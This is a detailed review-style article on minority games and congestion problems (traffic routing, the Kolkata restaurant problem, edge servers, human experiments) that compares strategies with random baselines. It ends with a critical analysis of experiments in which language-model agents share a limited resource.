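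The measure of efficiency is the average squared gap between a street's daily load and the average load of all streets. It combines fluctuations and unevenness, much as the squared deviation from capacity does for the bar. If the driving time on a street is proportional to its traffic, a smaller value means less total travel time.

The random level can be estimated by treating each route as a random set of 50 streets. With 600 drivers, the average load is 600 × 50/200 = 150. A driver's coin toss affects a street's load only if the street is on exactly one of the driver's two routes. This has probability 3/8, and the toss then adds a variance of 1/4. Daily fluctuations therefore contribute 600 × 3/8 × 1/4, or about 56, to the variance. Some streets are also on more drivers' routes than others, and these permanent differences contribute another 56. The total of about 112 is the same as if drivers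 drew a completely new route every day, but fixed routes make half of it permanent. Random drivers therefore load the streets unevenly regardless of their number. The figures for the grid will differ, because streets that are close together tend to be on the same routes.

When there were few drivers, optimizers did better than random drivers, and their advantage grew as traffic increased. At about three drivers per street, the optimizers were spread evenly over the city, so no route was reliably faster than another. With more drivers, they kept switching routes and traffic fluctuated much more. Random drivers then did better on the combined measure, even though it penalizes them for using the streets unevenly.

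De Martino and colleagues calculate a threshold of 2.96 drivers per street for a simplified version in which the streets on a route are unrelated. This is the reciprocal of the minority game's threshold of 0.3374 histories per agent, with streets in place of histories. Below 2.96 drivers per street, the drivers who can still adjust are too few to even out the load on every street.

In this model, though, perfectly even traffic would cut the total travel time of 600 random drivers by only about 0.5%. Total travel time is proportional to the average squared load, which is about 150² + 112 for random drivers and 150² for even traffic. On real roads, delays grow much faster once a street is nearly full, so the same swings in load would add more delay.

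### Noisy information and drivers' own effect on traffic

De Martino and colleagues also added random errors, or noise, to each driver's information about the route they had not taken, with separate errors for each driver. They tested this with 1,024 drivers, about five per street, where optimizers with exact information do worse than random drivers. Moderate noise made the optimizers do better than random drivers, while extreme noise made them choose at random. Less noise was enough when the simulation ran longer, which suggests that any amount, however small, would eventually work.

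The errors make drivers' scores differ more, so fewer drivers switch on the same day. This works only if the errors are independent, because drivers who all heard the same wrong bulletin would still react together.

Drivers can also account for their own effect on traffic, as agents can in the minority game. When they fully accounted for it, each settled on one route, the daily fluctuations disappeared, and no driver could gain by switching alone. Above the threshold, accounting for even a small part of this effect reduced the fluctuations sharply.

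A coin toss is a reasonable baseline in this model because both routes are equally long. Choosing one route at random and keeping it would be no better, because it would eliminate the daily fluctuations but double the permanent differences. A navigation service that assigned routes would be a harder baseline to beat. The drivers who allow for their own effect show that large improvements are possible even without such a service.

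Central control may matter most in heavy traffic. *The global benefit of randomness in individual routing on transportation networks* (2019) varies how greedily vehicles choose their paths. In light traffic, more vehicles arrived when each adapted its own greediness, but in heavy traffic, setting a single value for all vehicles worked better.

### When routes differ in length

Random choice is a much weaker baseline when some routes are obviously better than others. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates traffic on the road networks of three real towns, with between 222 and 1,035 drivers. Simulated human drivers first spend 200 days learning which routes suit them. Then 40% of the vehicles become automated and train for 6,000 simulated days with one of four learning algorithms. The table gives the automated vehicles' average travel time in minutes, using the best of three runs,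 and the average for all drivers before any vehicles were automated.

| Town | Random route | Best of the four algorithms | Route that is fastest on empty roads | Human drivers before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult | 3.58 | 3.12 | 3.01 | 3.15 |
| Provins | 3.04 | 2.92 | 2.76 | 2.80 |
| Ingolstadt | 4.81 | 4.55 | 4.37 | 4.21 |

The best algorithm beat random choice in every town, but it always did worse than vehicles that made no attempt to coordinate and took whichever route would be fastest on empty roads. Some algorithms did not beat random choice. For example, the one that did best in St. Arnoult averaged 3.14 minutes in Provins, slightly worse than random.

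Akman and colleagues also tested St. Arnoult with automated vehicles only, in case the empty-road rule had worked only because the other 60% of drivers avoid the crowded routes. Again, none of the algorithms beat the rule. A random driver often takes a needlessly long route, so an algorithm can beat random choice here just by learning which routes are short.

### The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem

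The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem is named after cheap lunch places where labourers who found one crowded had no time to walk to another. N customers choose simultaneously among N restaurants, each of which can serve one person. If several arrive at the same restaurant, it serves one of them at random and the others go hungry. The usual measure of success is the share of restaurants that serve somebody, which is also the share of customers who eat.

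*Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2010) derives the share of restaurants in use when N customers choose at random among N restaurants. Each customer avoids a given restaurant with probability 1 − 1/N, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ. This is 0.366 for 100 restaurants and approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as N grows. The share in use therefore approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. For 1,000 restaurants, its day-to-day standard deviation is only about one percentage point.

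This measure is related to the variance but can rank outcomes differently. There are as many customers as restaurants, and each restaurant can serve one customer, so every empty restaurant leaves one extra customer at another. The share of empty restaurants is therefore half the average gap between the number of customers at a restaurant and its capacity of one. The variance squares these gaps, which gives more weight to large crowds.

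Suppose 80 of 100 restaurants are in use. If 60 of them have one customer and 20 have two, the variance across all 100 restaurants is 0.4. If 79 have one customer and the last has 21, the variance is 4.2. The same number of people eat in both cases, but dividing by 0.99, the variance under random choice, gives fluctuation ratios of about 0.4 and 4.2. The share of restaurants in use is a suitable measure for restaurants, because each person turned away misses one meal however large the crowd is. Variance suits roads better, because every additional driver slows down all the others.

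### Learning rules, turns and assigned seats

*The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (2007) reported that random choice beats some simple forms of learning. The table compares random choice with several rules from later work.

| Rule | Share of restaurants in use | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| Go only where nobody went yesterday | 46% | Few |
| Prefer restaurants in proportion to their rank | 57–58% | None |
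| Choose at random | 63% | None |
| Return with probability 1/n after a day with n customers, otherwise go elsewhere at random | 80% | About 10 |
| The same, but whoever was served always returns | 100% | About 2.7 × N |
| Take turns | 100% | At most N |
| Central assignment | 100% | None |

Avoiding yesterday's crowds fails because everybody does it. If 46% of the restaurants were in use yesterday, all the customers choose among the other 54% today and leave some of those empty.

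The rule that reaches 80% works better because only some of the customers in a crowd leave. Ghosh and colleagues derive the figure by ignoring crowds of more than two. Let a be the share of restaurants that are empty, which must equal the share with two customers. Each customer in a pair leaves with probability 1/2, so on average one person leaves per pair. These people fill empty restaurants amounting to a × a of the total. A pair's own restaurant becomes empty if both leave and nobody else arrives, which adds a(1 − a)/4 to the empty share. The two amounts are equal when a = 1/5, so 80% of restaurants are in use.

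Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti (2023), in *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence*, changed this rule so that the customer who was served always returns. A restaurant that has served someone then never empties, and eventually every restaurant has a customer. But the last hungry customer has to find the last empty restaurant by chance, which takes about 200 days on average with 100 restaurants. Biswas and colleagues suggest that when customers remember only the previous day, the time needed to reach full use always grows with N, though their evidence is mostly from simulations.

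Taking turns is faster and needs little information. All the customers know the same ranking of the restaurants. A customer who was served goes to the next restaurant up the ranking the following day, or to the bottom one after the top one. A customer who was turned away returns to the same restaurant. Gaps, meaning restaurants with no customers, therefore move around the ranking one place a day until they reach a restaurant that turned someone away, which happens within N days. From then on, everybody eats every day and visits each restaurant in turn.

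This requires a customer who has just eaten at the best restaurant to go to the worst one next. Ghosh and colleagues concede that a short-sighted customer would find this hard to justify. It can also be slow. With 10,000 customers, it might take up to 27 years of daily lunches, while the 80% rule would still take only about ten days.

Random choice is a fair baseline for strangers on their first day but a weak one for regular customers in a small town. With 20 restaurants, taking turns would feed everybody within three weeks. A planner could feed everybody on the first day by assigning each customer a different restaurant.

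Some papers use a stricter version in which a crowded restaurant serves nobody. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* gives the random level for this version as 1/e, or about 37%, and reports that learning raises it to between 50% and 80%. The 80% seems to come from the version in which a crowded restaurant serves one person, where the random level is 63%. In Ghosh and colleagues' simplified calculation, only 60% of restaurants have exactly one customer. Learning therefore raises the level from 63% to 80% when a crowded restaurant serves one person, and from 37% to about 60% when it serves nobody. Comparing 37% with 80% makes learning look about twice as effective as it is.

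### Switching servers on and off

Engineers have applied the minority game to computing and transport. *Computation Offloading and Activation of Mobile Edge Computing Servers* (Ranadheera, Maghsudi and Hossain, 2017) models 21 small servers that process jobs for mobile phones. In each period, every server decides whether to be active, and the active ones share 500 jobs equally. The best number of active servers is 15, because with too many, each earns less than a set minimum reward, and with too few, users wait too long. After each period, a base station announces only whether more than 15 servers were active.

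Each server had two fixed strategies, as in the standard minority game. Over 10,000 periods, these servers scored better on average than servers that tossed a fair coin, but worse than servers under central control.

Coin flipping is easy to beat because it activates 10.5 servers on average, when the target is 15. Its mean squared deviation from the target is 25.5. If each server were active with probability 15/21, the mean squared deviation would be 4.3.

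The scoring complicates the choice of baseline. An active server gets a point if at most 15 are active, and an inactive one gets a point if more than 15 are. The binomial formula gives these average scores:

| How servers decide | Average number active | Average score per server |
|---|---|---|
| Active with probability 15/21 | 15 | 0.46 |
| Fair coin | 10.5 | 0.49 |
| Active with probability 0.6 | 12.6 | 0.55 |
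| The same 15 always active | 15 | 0.71 |

Servers that are active with probability 15/21 come closest to the target but score worst, because all the active ones lose their point if even one too many is active. A probability of 0.6 scores better than the coin without any learning, so it would be a fairer test. Central assignment is also easy here, since the base station already sends a message after every period and could instead announce once which 15 servers should stay on.

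*Mobile Edge Computation Offloading Using Game Theory and Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by the same researchers, measures efficiency by the variance per server and equates zero variance with Nash equilibrium. But the variance is zero if the same ten servers are always active, and this is not an equilibrium because any inactive server would gain by switching on.

### Passengers who may ignore a no-boarding rule

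A bus that falls behind schedule has to pick up more people at each stop, which delays it further until the next bus catches up. *No-boarding buses* (Saw and Chew, 2019) studies a rule that lets a slow bus refuse new passengers. People at the stop can obey or board anyway, and those who board win if few enough do. The simulated passengers use minority game strategies to decide.

Different people are at the stop each time, so Saw and Chew first tested a minority game in which a random half of the agents play each round. The large swings that normally occur when agents have short memories disappeared. A planner who relied on the standard game would therefore expect crowds of rule-breakers that this version does not produce.

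Random attendance also limits how well the agents can coordinate. Suppose half of a large population always chooses option 1 and the other half always chooses option 0. The split would be even if everybody played, but when only a random half plays, the number of each kind varies by chance, and the variance is still about half what random choice would give. The best fluctuation ratio that fixed roles can achieve in this game is therefore 0.5, which makes random choice a harder baseline to beat than usual.

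Passengers who rarely meet cannot easily take turns either. The driver could control the number exactly by letting only the first few people in the queue board. However, Saw and Chew want to leave room for people who urgently need to travel, and the driver can't identify them by their place in the queue.

### A bar that sets its own prices

Recent work on El Farol gives customers less information. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game* (June 2026) describes a bar where customers who attend learn only who else they saw there, and those who stay home learn nothing. The bar also changes its prices. The paper contains no simulations, but Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) simulate ten such customers in *AI-Farol*. They pair four kinds of customer with four kinds of bar and run each pairing ten times.

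When the price was fixed, customers who averaged their recent observations kept attendance at about 5.7. Other customers used a more sophisticated method that shifts weight towards the attendance rules that have performed best. They almost stopped coming, with an average attendance of 0.1 after 1,000 rounds. When the bar learned to adjust its price, their attendance rose to 8.6.

Customers were right to stay away from the bar, though Polenakis and colleagues describe the empty bar as a market failure. Subtracting the bar's profit from total welfare gives the customers' combined gain. By this measure, the customers who kept coming at the fixed price lost 20.5 per round, and the sophisticated customers who returned when the price became adjustable lost 6.8. Always staying home earns zero, which is better than either loss, so high attendance was not a sign that customers had coordinated well.

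None of the four kinds of customer chooses at random. The simplest kind serves as the baseline, but it already reacts to past attendance, so comparing the other kinds with it can't isolate the effect of reacting. If customers decided independently and average attendance were 5.7, weekly attendance would have a standard deviation of about 1.6. The reported standard deviations measure variation between runs rather than between weeks, so they can't be compared with this figure.

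## Experiments with human players

Since the 1980s, economists and psychologists have paid people, mostly students, to play these games at separate computers without talking. The groups usually fluctuate less than zero-intelligence agents would, though sometimes only slightly. Much of the reduction comes from players settling into different habits.

### Why entry into markets looked like magic

In a market-entry game, players decide whether to enter a market with a known capacity. Staying out pays a fixed amount, and entering pays less the more people enter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported the first experiment of this kind in 1988. *The Minority Game Unpacked* (Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner, 2011) reports that the average number of entrants was very close to capacity. Kahneman likened this to magic, because the players had no way to arrange who should enter.

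Later experiments confirmed the result. Erev and Rapoport (1998) found in *Coordination, “Magic,” and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* that groups of 12 converged quickly to equilibrium. Rapoport, Seale and colleagues (1998) report in *Equilibrium play in large group market entry games* that Nash equilibrium described total entry extremely well, although individuals behaved very differently from each other and did not become more alike with practice.

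Average entry close to capacity is weak evidence of coordination, as it was at El Farol, because players entering independently at the right rate would produce the same average. People still have to find that rate, and they don't always succeed. Devetag and colleagues cite an experiment by Zwick and Rapoport in which even average entry failed to converge to equilibrium when payoffs were nonlinear and mistakes cost more.

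### Fluctuations in four experiments

Chmura and Pitz (2006), in *Successful strategies in repeated minority games*, had groups of nine players choose between two roads 100 times. Everybody on the less crowded road earned a point, which was worth money at the end. Players in six groups learned only whether they had won, while those in six others also learned how many people had taken each road.

Chmura and Pitz don't give a random baseline, but nine players tossing coins would have a variance of 9/4 = 2.25, or a standard deviation of 1.5. In the groups with less feedback, the standard deviation was between 1.28 and 1.50, and the average fluctuation ratio was 0.85. Any one of these groups could be close to random, but over all 600 rounds the ratio is more than 2.5 standard errors below 1. With more feedback, the average ratio was 0.48, and the best group reached 0.20.

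The winnings follow the same pattern. In a group of nine, a player who chooses at random wins 36.3 rounds out of 100 on average, and the highest possible group average is 44.4. Players with less feedback won 37.4 rounds, based on the six group averages (the paper's overall figure of 37.89 seems to be a misprint). Players with more feedback won 40.8, achieving over half of the possible improvement on random choice.

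In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had groups of 18 people choose between a main road and a side road in each of 200 rounds. With n drivers on it, the main road took 6 + 2n minutes and the side road 12 + 3n, so both took 30 minutes when 12 people chose the main road and 6 the side road. Players earned 40 points minus their travel time. Half of the groups saw only the time on their own road, and the other half saw both times.

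The average number of players on the side road was almost exactly six, but the number fluctuated until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94. Selten and colleagues call these fluctuations substantial. They are large relative to an equilibrium in which the same six people always take the side road, but in all 12 groups they were smaller than in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where the standard deviation would be 1.98.

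In the experiment by Devetag and colleagues, the players in a three-player minority game were teams of three people, who discussed each choice on camera. Each of the 12 groups of three teams played 100 rounds. A team earned €0.75 whenever it was the only one to choose its option out of the two available. In half of the groups, teams learned which option had won, and in the other half they saw what each team had chosen. Three players who choose by coin toss produce a winner in 75% of rounds. The teams produced a winner in 84% of rounds, and 10 of the 12 groups exceeded 75%.

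In *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, Duffy and Hopkins (2004) had nine groups of six players play a market-entry game for 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8. A single entrant earned $10.20, and each additional entrant lowered the payoff to entering by $2, so entering paid more than staying out only if no more than two players entered. Players received their earnings from four randomly drawn rounds. Three groups saw only their own payoffs and did not know that they were playing against anyone. Three others knew the payoff rule and learned how many people had entered, and the last three also saw each player's choices.

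The table compares the average variance in each condition with that of players who choose independently, all with the same probability. For the road and entry games, that probability is the overall frequency with which people chose the option. For the three teams, both variances are measured from the midpoint of 1.5 and calculated from the share of rounds with a winner.

| Experiment | Feedback | Random variance | Observed variance | Fluctuation ratio |
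|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chmura and Pitz, 9 players | Own result | 2.25 | 1.91 | 0.85 |
| | Also numbers on both roads | 2.25 | 1.07 | 0.48 |
| Selten and colleagues, 18 players | Own travel time | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| | Travel times on both roads | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.70 |
| Devetag and colleagues, 3 teams | Winning option | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| | Also every team's choice | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Duffy and Hopkins, 6 players | Own payoff | 1.29 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
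| | Payoff rule and number of entrants | 1.40 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| | Also every player's choice | 1.39 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

An earlier experiment with five players and 100 rounds had a similar result. In *Coordination and Self-Organization in Minority Games*, Bottazzi and Devetag (2002) found more winners on average than in the mixed equilibrium under every condition they tried. Five players who toss coins produce an average of 1.56 winners per round, and the maximum is two.

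Smaller fluctuations did not always mean higher earnings. In all nine of Duffy and Hopkins's groups, players averaged less than the $8 per round they could have earned by always staying out. The game's symmetric mixed equilibrium, which is the random baseline based on players' own incentives, also pays $8, because players enter so rarely that only 1.3 of the six do so on average. In the experiment, about two entered. The random baseline that suits whoever runs the resource has each player enter independently with probability 1/3, which matches the capacity of two on average. It pays $7.62, and eight of the nine groups earned more than that.

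### Whether more feedback helps

Groups with more feedback fluctuated less in all four experiments, but the size of the effect varied. Chmura and Pitz found a large, statistically significant effect, while Selten and colleagues found a small but significant one. For the teams, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.29). Bottazzi and Devetag found no significant gain from showing players everybody's choices. In the published version of their study, *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (2007), showing players more than the last round's result did seem to help.

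One likely reason for the differences is that players could learn more from their payoffs in some games than in others. In Chmura and Pitz's game, a win paid the same whether the split was 4 to 5 or 1 to 8, so being told the numbers on each road gave players new information. Someone who lost by 5 to 4 could see that not many people needed to move. Selten and colleagues' drivers could already tell from their own travel time roughly how crowded their road was. Payoffs in Duffy and Hopkins's game also depended on the number of entrants, and announcing that number made little difference.

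Bottazzi and Devetag's result fits this explanation less well, because their winners also received a fixed payoff. But their groups were smaller. Five coin-tossers split as evenly as possible in 63% of rounds, and nine do so in 49%, so the exact split is less informative with five players. An experiment that varied only the number of players could test whether group size matters.

Seeing who chose what had the largest effect in Duffy and Hopkins's game, but little or none in the minority games. The payoffs may explain this too. When the same two people always enter the market, they earn $8.20 and the others earn $8.00, so nobody has much reason to object. In a minority game, players who are always in the majority earn nothing, so they have good reason to keep switching even if they can see what the others are doing. However, Duffy and Hopkins's estimate is imprecise because they had only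 three groups per condition.

### Habits that fit together

Some of the reduction could come from players' different fixed habits rather than from reactions to each other. Duffy and Hopkins report how often each player entered, so we can calculate how much of it does. The next table shows this calculation for the last 50 rounds, when players' habits were more settled. The middle column is the sum of the individual variances, which equals the variance that independent players with these entry rates would produce.

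| Feedback | Same entry rate for everyone | Each player's own entry rate | Observed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Payoff rule and number of entrants | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Also every player's choice | 1.36 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Differences in players' habits account for all of the reduction in the first row, about three quarters of it in the second and over 90% in the third. Little of the reduction can therefore come from players offsetting each other's choices from one round to the next.

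However, players must have developed these habits in response to the other players. If people had arrived with these habits and been grouped by chance, the variance in average entry between groups would have been about 0.86. The actual variance across the nine groups was 0.07, with average entry always between 1.5 and 2.4. Even people who did not know they had opponents developed habits that roughly filled the market, presumably because entering paid badly whenever too many others entered.

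With full feedback, two of the three groups reached a perfect division of roles and kept it to the end. In one, the same two players entered in every round from round 54 on, and in the other, two players did so for the last 15 rounds. The third group managed it for only seven rounds. Duffy and Hopkins prove that two standard models of learning, including a very simple one in which people repeat whatever has paid well, lead to this kind of sorting in the long run. But neither model uses information about who chose what, so neither can explain why that information sped up sorting so much.

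The teams in the minority game also had to learn. They produced a winner in 73% of the first 25 rounds, which is no better than coin-tossing, and in 92% of the last 25. None of the 12 groups got worse. The observed variance in the last 25 rounds averaged 0.40, compared with 0.75 for coin-tossers and 0.49 for independent teams with the same habits, so habits again explain about three quarters of the reduction. In one group, one team always chose A and another always chose B, so the third lost all 25 rounds whatever it did.

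Selten and colleagues don't report how often each driver took the side road, but they count road changes. A driver who chooses independently each round with a fixed probability p changes roads with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of that driver's choice. In a group of such drivers, the average number of changes per round would therefore be twice the variance of the number on the side road, even if p differed between drivers. The drivers who saw only their own travel time made 4.8 changes per round, which implies a variance of 2.4, but the actual variance was 3.2. Fixed habits alone can't produce both figures. The drivers must have stayed on the same road for long stretches, reacted to events in similar ways, or both.

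The same calculation isn't possible for Chmura and Pitz's experiment because the road changes in their table are identical, session by session, to those of Selten and colleagues, who had twice as many players per group. The figures agree with a calculation in the text of Selten and colleagues' study, so they probably come from that study.

### How people react to good and bad results

Selten and colleagues did find signs of shared reactions. They measured whether each driver was more likely to change roads after a payoff below the equilibrium level of 10 or after one above it. They classified 44% of drivers as direct responders, who tended to change roads after a low payoff, and 14% as contrary responders, who tended to change after a high one, perhaps because they expected it to attract other drivers. The other 42% showed no strong tendency.

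Direct responders who have just shared a crowded road tend to leave it together, which increases the fluctuations. Contrary responders on the same road tend to stay, and those on the quiet road tend to leave, which makes room for the newcomers. Contrary responders act like the anticrowd in the minority game, but there were only about a third as many of them as direct responders. This could help explain why the drivers did only moderately better than random.

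In both road experiments, people who changed roads more often generally earned less. Chmura and Pitz conclude that attempts to do better by switching are unsuccessful on average. But low earnings could also cause the switching, since direct responders switch because they have been doing badly. Staying on one road also can't be good advice for everyone in a minority game, because if all nine players followed it, the same five or more would lose every round.

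### Few people try to choose at random

In the recorded discussions, only 0.6% of the teams' suggestions about what to choose were to randomise. Teams repeated their previous choice about 74% of the time after a win and about as often after a loss, whereas players tossing a coin would repeat it 50% of the time. Proposals to take turns at winning were even rarer than suggestions to randomise, so the teams' success owed almost nothing to cooperation in the ordinary sense.

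The 0.6% probably understates how arbitrary the choices were. About two thirds of the classified arguments proposed an action without giving any reason, and a proposal such as "let's take A" may have been a random pick. Devetag and colleagues also cite *The Minority of Three-Game* (Chmura, Güth and colleagues, 2010), which reports an experiment where players could have their choice made at random. Only 25% chose to do so by coin toss. Most people evidently prefer to decide for themselves, even in a game where tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium strategy.

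When the teams did give reasons, they talked mostly about what the other teams had done or would do next, and about their own past results. Only 4% of their arguments were about what other teams believed. Teams that made more of these arguments earned significantly more, although this correlation comes from only 36 teams.

People may also follow a rule for one decision while making another at random. Rapoport, Seale and Winter (2000), in *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games*, let players enter either of two markets or stay out. With experience, most players entered only if the combined capacity was above or below a personal cutoff, but they chose between the markets at random, with probabilities that depended on the two capacities.

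In *The Interactive Minority Game* (2004), hundreds of people played online against computer agents. In easier games, they used short-term trends. As the games became harder, they switched to highly repetitive choices, ignoring the game's history, and still did better than random choice. This shows that an individual can benefit from a rigid habit against programmed opponents, but not that a group of people with such habits would coordinate.

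### Taxi drivers in Singapore

Tests against a random baseline seem to be confined to the laboratory. The closest field study, *No Magic for Market Entry in the Field* (Xia and Chong, 2021), analyses three months of earnings and movements for 2,728 taxi drivers in Singapore. It divides the island into 29 markets and finds that drivers could have improved 68% of their decisions about which market to enter. Marginal wages differed between markets by 20% on average, whereas in equilibrium drivers would have moved until the gap closed. Xia and Chong attribute the gap to drivers' lack of knowledge about the markets.

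Comparing the drivers with equilibrium doesn't show whether they did better than random. If one of the 29 markets paid best and drivers chose among all 29 at random, they could have improved 97% of their decisions. That baseline is too easy to beat, because no driver would cross the island for every fare. A fair test would compare how much the number of taxis in each market fluctuated with how much it would fluctuate if drivers chose at random among the markets within reach.

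## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have recently begun to test agents run by large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in these games. In each round, a program sends every agent a text with the rules and recent results, and the model replies with a choice. In most of these experiments, the agents used the resource less effectively than zero-intelligence agents would have. Some requested it too often, and others made choices that were too similar. Researchers can't distinguish these two problems by counting overloads.

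### Overloads in groups of three or four

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, in which three or four agents shared a supply of one or two units. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have replaced all six.

An agent that requested a unit scored 1 if the supply covered all requests and −1 if it did not. The scores were reversed for an agent that held back. The agents received the number of players, the capacity, the last five to ten attendance figures, and instructions to maximise their own score.

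The baseline was random agents that each request a unit with probability L/N, where L is the number of units and N is the number of agents. When four agents share two units, each requests with probability 1/2, and the supply is overloaded whenever three or four request, which happens in 31.25% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and the larger ones in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models can make a shared system less safe.

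They also warn that this comparison is confounded. The number of agents, the capacity, the model size, the personalities described in the prompts and the source of randomness all varied between runs, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Personality alone can make a larger difference than the gap between the two groups of models. When three agents running on larger models shared one unit, they overloaded it in 25% of rounds if their prompts described them as cautious, 70% if contrarian and 81% if inclined to expect trends to continue. The random baseline for that game is 25.9%.

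### Over-requesting or herding?

Mori and Johnson suggest that the larger models overloaded the supply because their choices were correlated. But as with the three optimists described earlier, independent agents could overload it just as often. If four agents each request with probability p, the probability of an overload is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 4p³ − 3p⁴.

This equals 72.5% when p is about 0.74, and 53.8% when p is about 0.64.

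Herding alone cannot explain why the larger models overloaded 72.5% of rounds. Every overloaded round has at least three requests, so these models must have averaged at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2, requests per round, even if they requested nothing in the other rounds. That is more than the two available units, whether or not the models also herded. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 1.6 for the smaller models, so herding around the right average could still explain their overloaded rounds.

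Requesting more than half the time is also what the scoring rewards. Suppose the other three agents each request with probability p. Requesting wins if at most one of them requests, which has probability (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)². Holding back wins only if all three request, which has probability p³. Setting the two equal gives

p³ − 3p² + 1 = 0,

so the symmetric equilibrium is p = 0.653, and the supply is overloaded in 56.8% of rounds.

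| How the four agents decide | Probability of requesting | Average requests | Overloaded rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline, L/N | 0.5 | 2.0 | 31.25% |
| Independently, matching the smaller models' overloads | 0.636 | 2.5 | 53.8% |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 0.653 | 2.6 | 56.8% |
| Independently, matching the larger models' overloads | 0.742 | 3.0 | 72.5% |

The smaller models overloaded the supply about as often as rational players who cannot tell one another apart would, and the larger models did so more often. Over 100 independent rounds, the equilibrium rate would have a standard error of about five percentage points, so a rate of 72.5% would be hard to attribute to chance.

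Agents following their instructions would not stay at the baseline. Against three coin-tossers, an agent wins half the time if it requests and one time in eight if it holds back, so it would do better to request every time. If all the agents reason this way, each wins only 28% of rounds in equilibrium, compared with 31% at the baseline.

Mori and Johnson prefer L/N for the system's safety, and acknowledge that a lower probability would cause even fewer overloads but waste more of the supply. Safety is a good reason to use L/N as the system's target, but a weaker reason to blame the agents' reasoning for missing it, because the scoring gives them an incentive to deviate. If holding back always scored zero, the equilibrium would be exactly 1/2, and overloads would fall to the baseline level with no change in how well the agents reason.

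The 72.5% overload rate is hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper. With that many overloads, the average agent must have requested during an overload in at least 54% of all rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models in a cluster of 42 agents that averaged only 20.6%. Even if the other 23 agents in the cluster had never requested during an overload, the 20 could not have averaged 54%. The two figures may come from different runs.

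That cluster is one of three types of agent, which the paper calls tribes. About half of the 154 agents belong to a type that requested in 85% of rounds on average, and a quarter belong to a type that requested in only 20%. Human players developed different habits in response to each other, but the prompts explain much of the difference between these agents. Those described as optimists mostly fell into the first type, and those described as cautious mostly fell into the second. In some runs, the program also reversed 15% of decisions at random, so an agent that always chose to request would have actually requested in 85% of rounds.

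### Scarce and plentiful resources

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that the scarcity of the resource determines whether more sophisticated agents help. In the experiments, seven agents shared one to six units of a resource. The agents ran on six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters: GPT-2 (used for two agents), GPT-2 Medium, and two sizes each of Pythia and OPT.

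These models didn't choose whether to request. Each received the recent numbers of requests as a string of digits and predicted the next one. Johnson's program used the prediction to calculate the probability x that demand would not exceed capacity. It then made the agent request with probability

px + (1 − p)(1 − x),

where p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite.

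The simplest population chose at random with probability L/N. The more sophisticated ones had diverse models, dispositions that changed with experience and, at the highest level, groups that agents could join or leave. The random agents caused the fewest overloads when the resource was scarce, but the sophisticated populations caused fewer when it could serve more than about half of the agents. Johnson therefore recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars sharing two charging stations, but diverse models that learn if there are five stations.

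Agents who ignore the capacity and request half the time would produce a similar pattern, as the binomial formula shows.

| Units available to seven agents | Overloads, random with probability L/N | Overloads, fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between three and four units, as do Johnson's populations. With one unit, the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for fair coin flips.

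The design makes this explanation plausible. In the populations with learning and different models, dispositions were initially spread evenly from 0 to 1. If all the models made the same forecast, the average probability of requesting would be 1/2, whatever the capacity. Johnson also reports that the most sophisticated agents made only about three or four requests per round even when more units were available.

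The overload rate is therefore low when resources are plentiful partly because the agents leave units unused. If they make 3.5 requests on average when five units are available, the squared gap between the average and capacity is 2.25, even before counting variation around that average. Random agents who request with probability L/N have a total expected squared deviation of only 1.43. By this measure, the random agents do better both when resources are scarce and when they are plentiful.

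Johnson also finds that some individuals profit from the overloads. With one unit, agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds in the most sophisticated population. But an agent that never requested anything would have won 91.5%, because holding back counts as a win when the supply is overloaded.

### Showing agents what the others did

Language-model agents may do worse when they learn more about each other. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B play an El Farol game for 20 rounds. Agents who went to the bar earned 10 each if at most six went and lost 2 each if more did. Agents who stayed home earned 1 each. The agents always learned the previous round's attendance, and in some conditions they also saw the choices of certain other agents.

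The table compares their results with those of several simple rules, which can be calculated from the payoffs. As in the experiment, each round counts 5% less than the one before.

| How the ten customers decide | Combined payoff |
|---|---|
| The same six always go | 821 |
| Fair coin | 510 |
| Go with probability 0.6 | 375 |
| Language-model agents who see only total attendance | 192 |
| Symmetric equilibrium, go with probability 0.71 | 128 |
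| Everybody stays home | 128 |
| Language-model agents who also see everyone's past choices | 125 |

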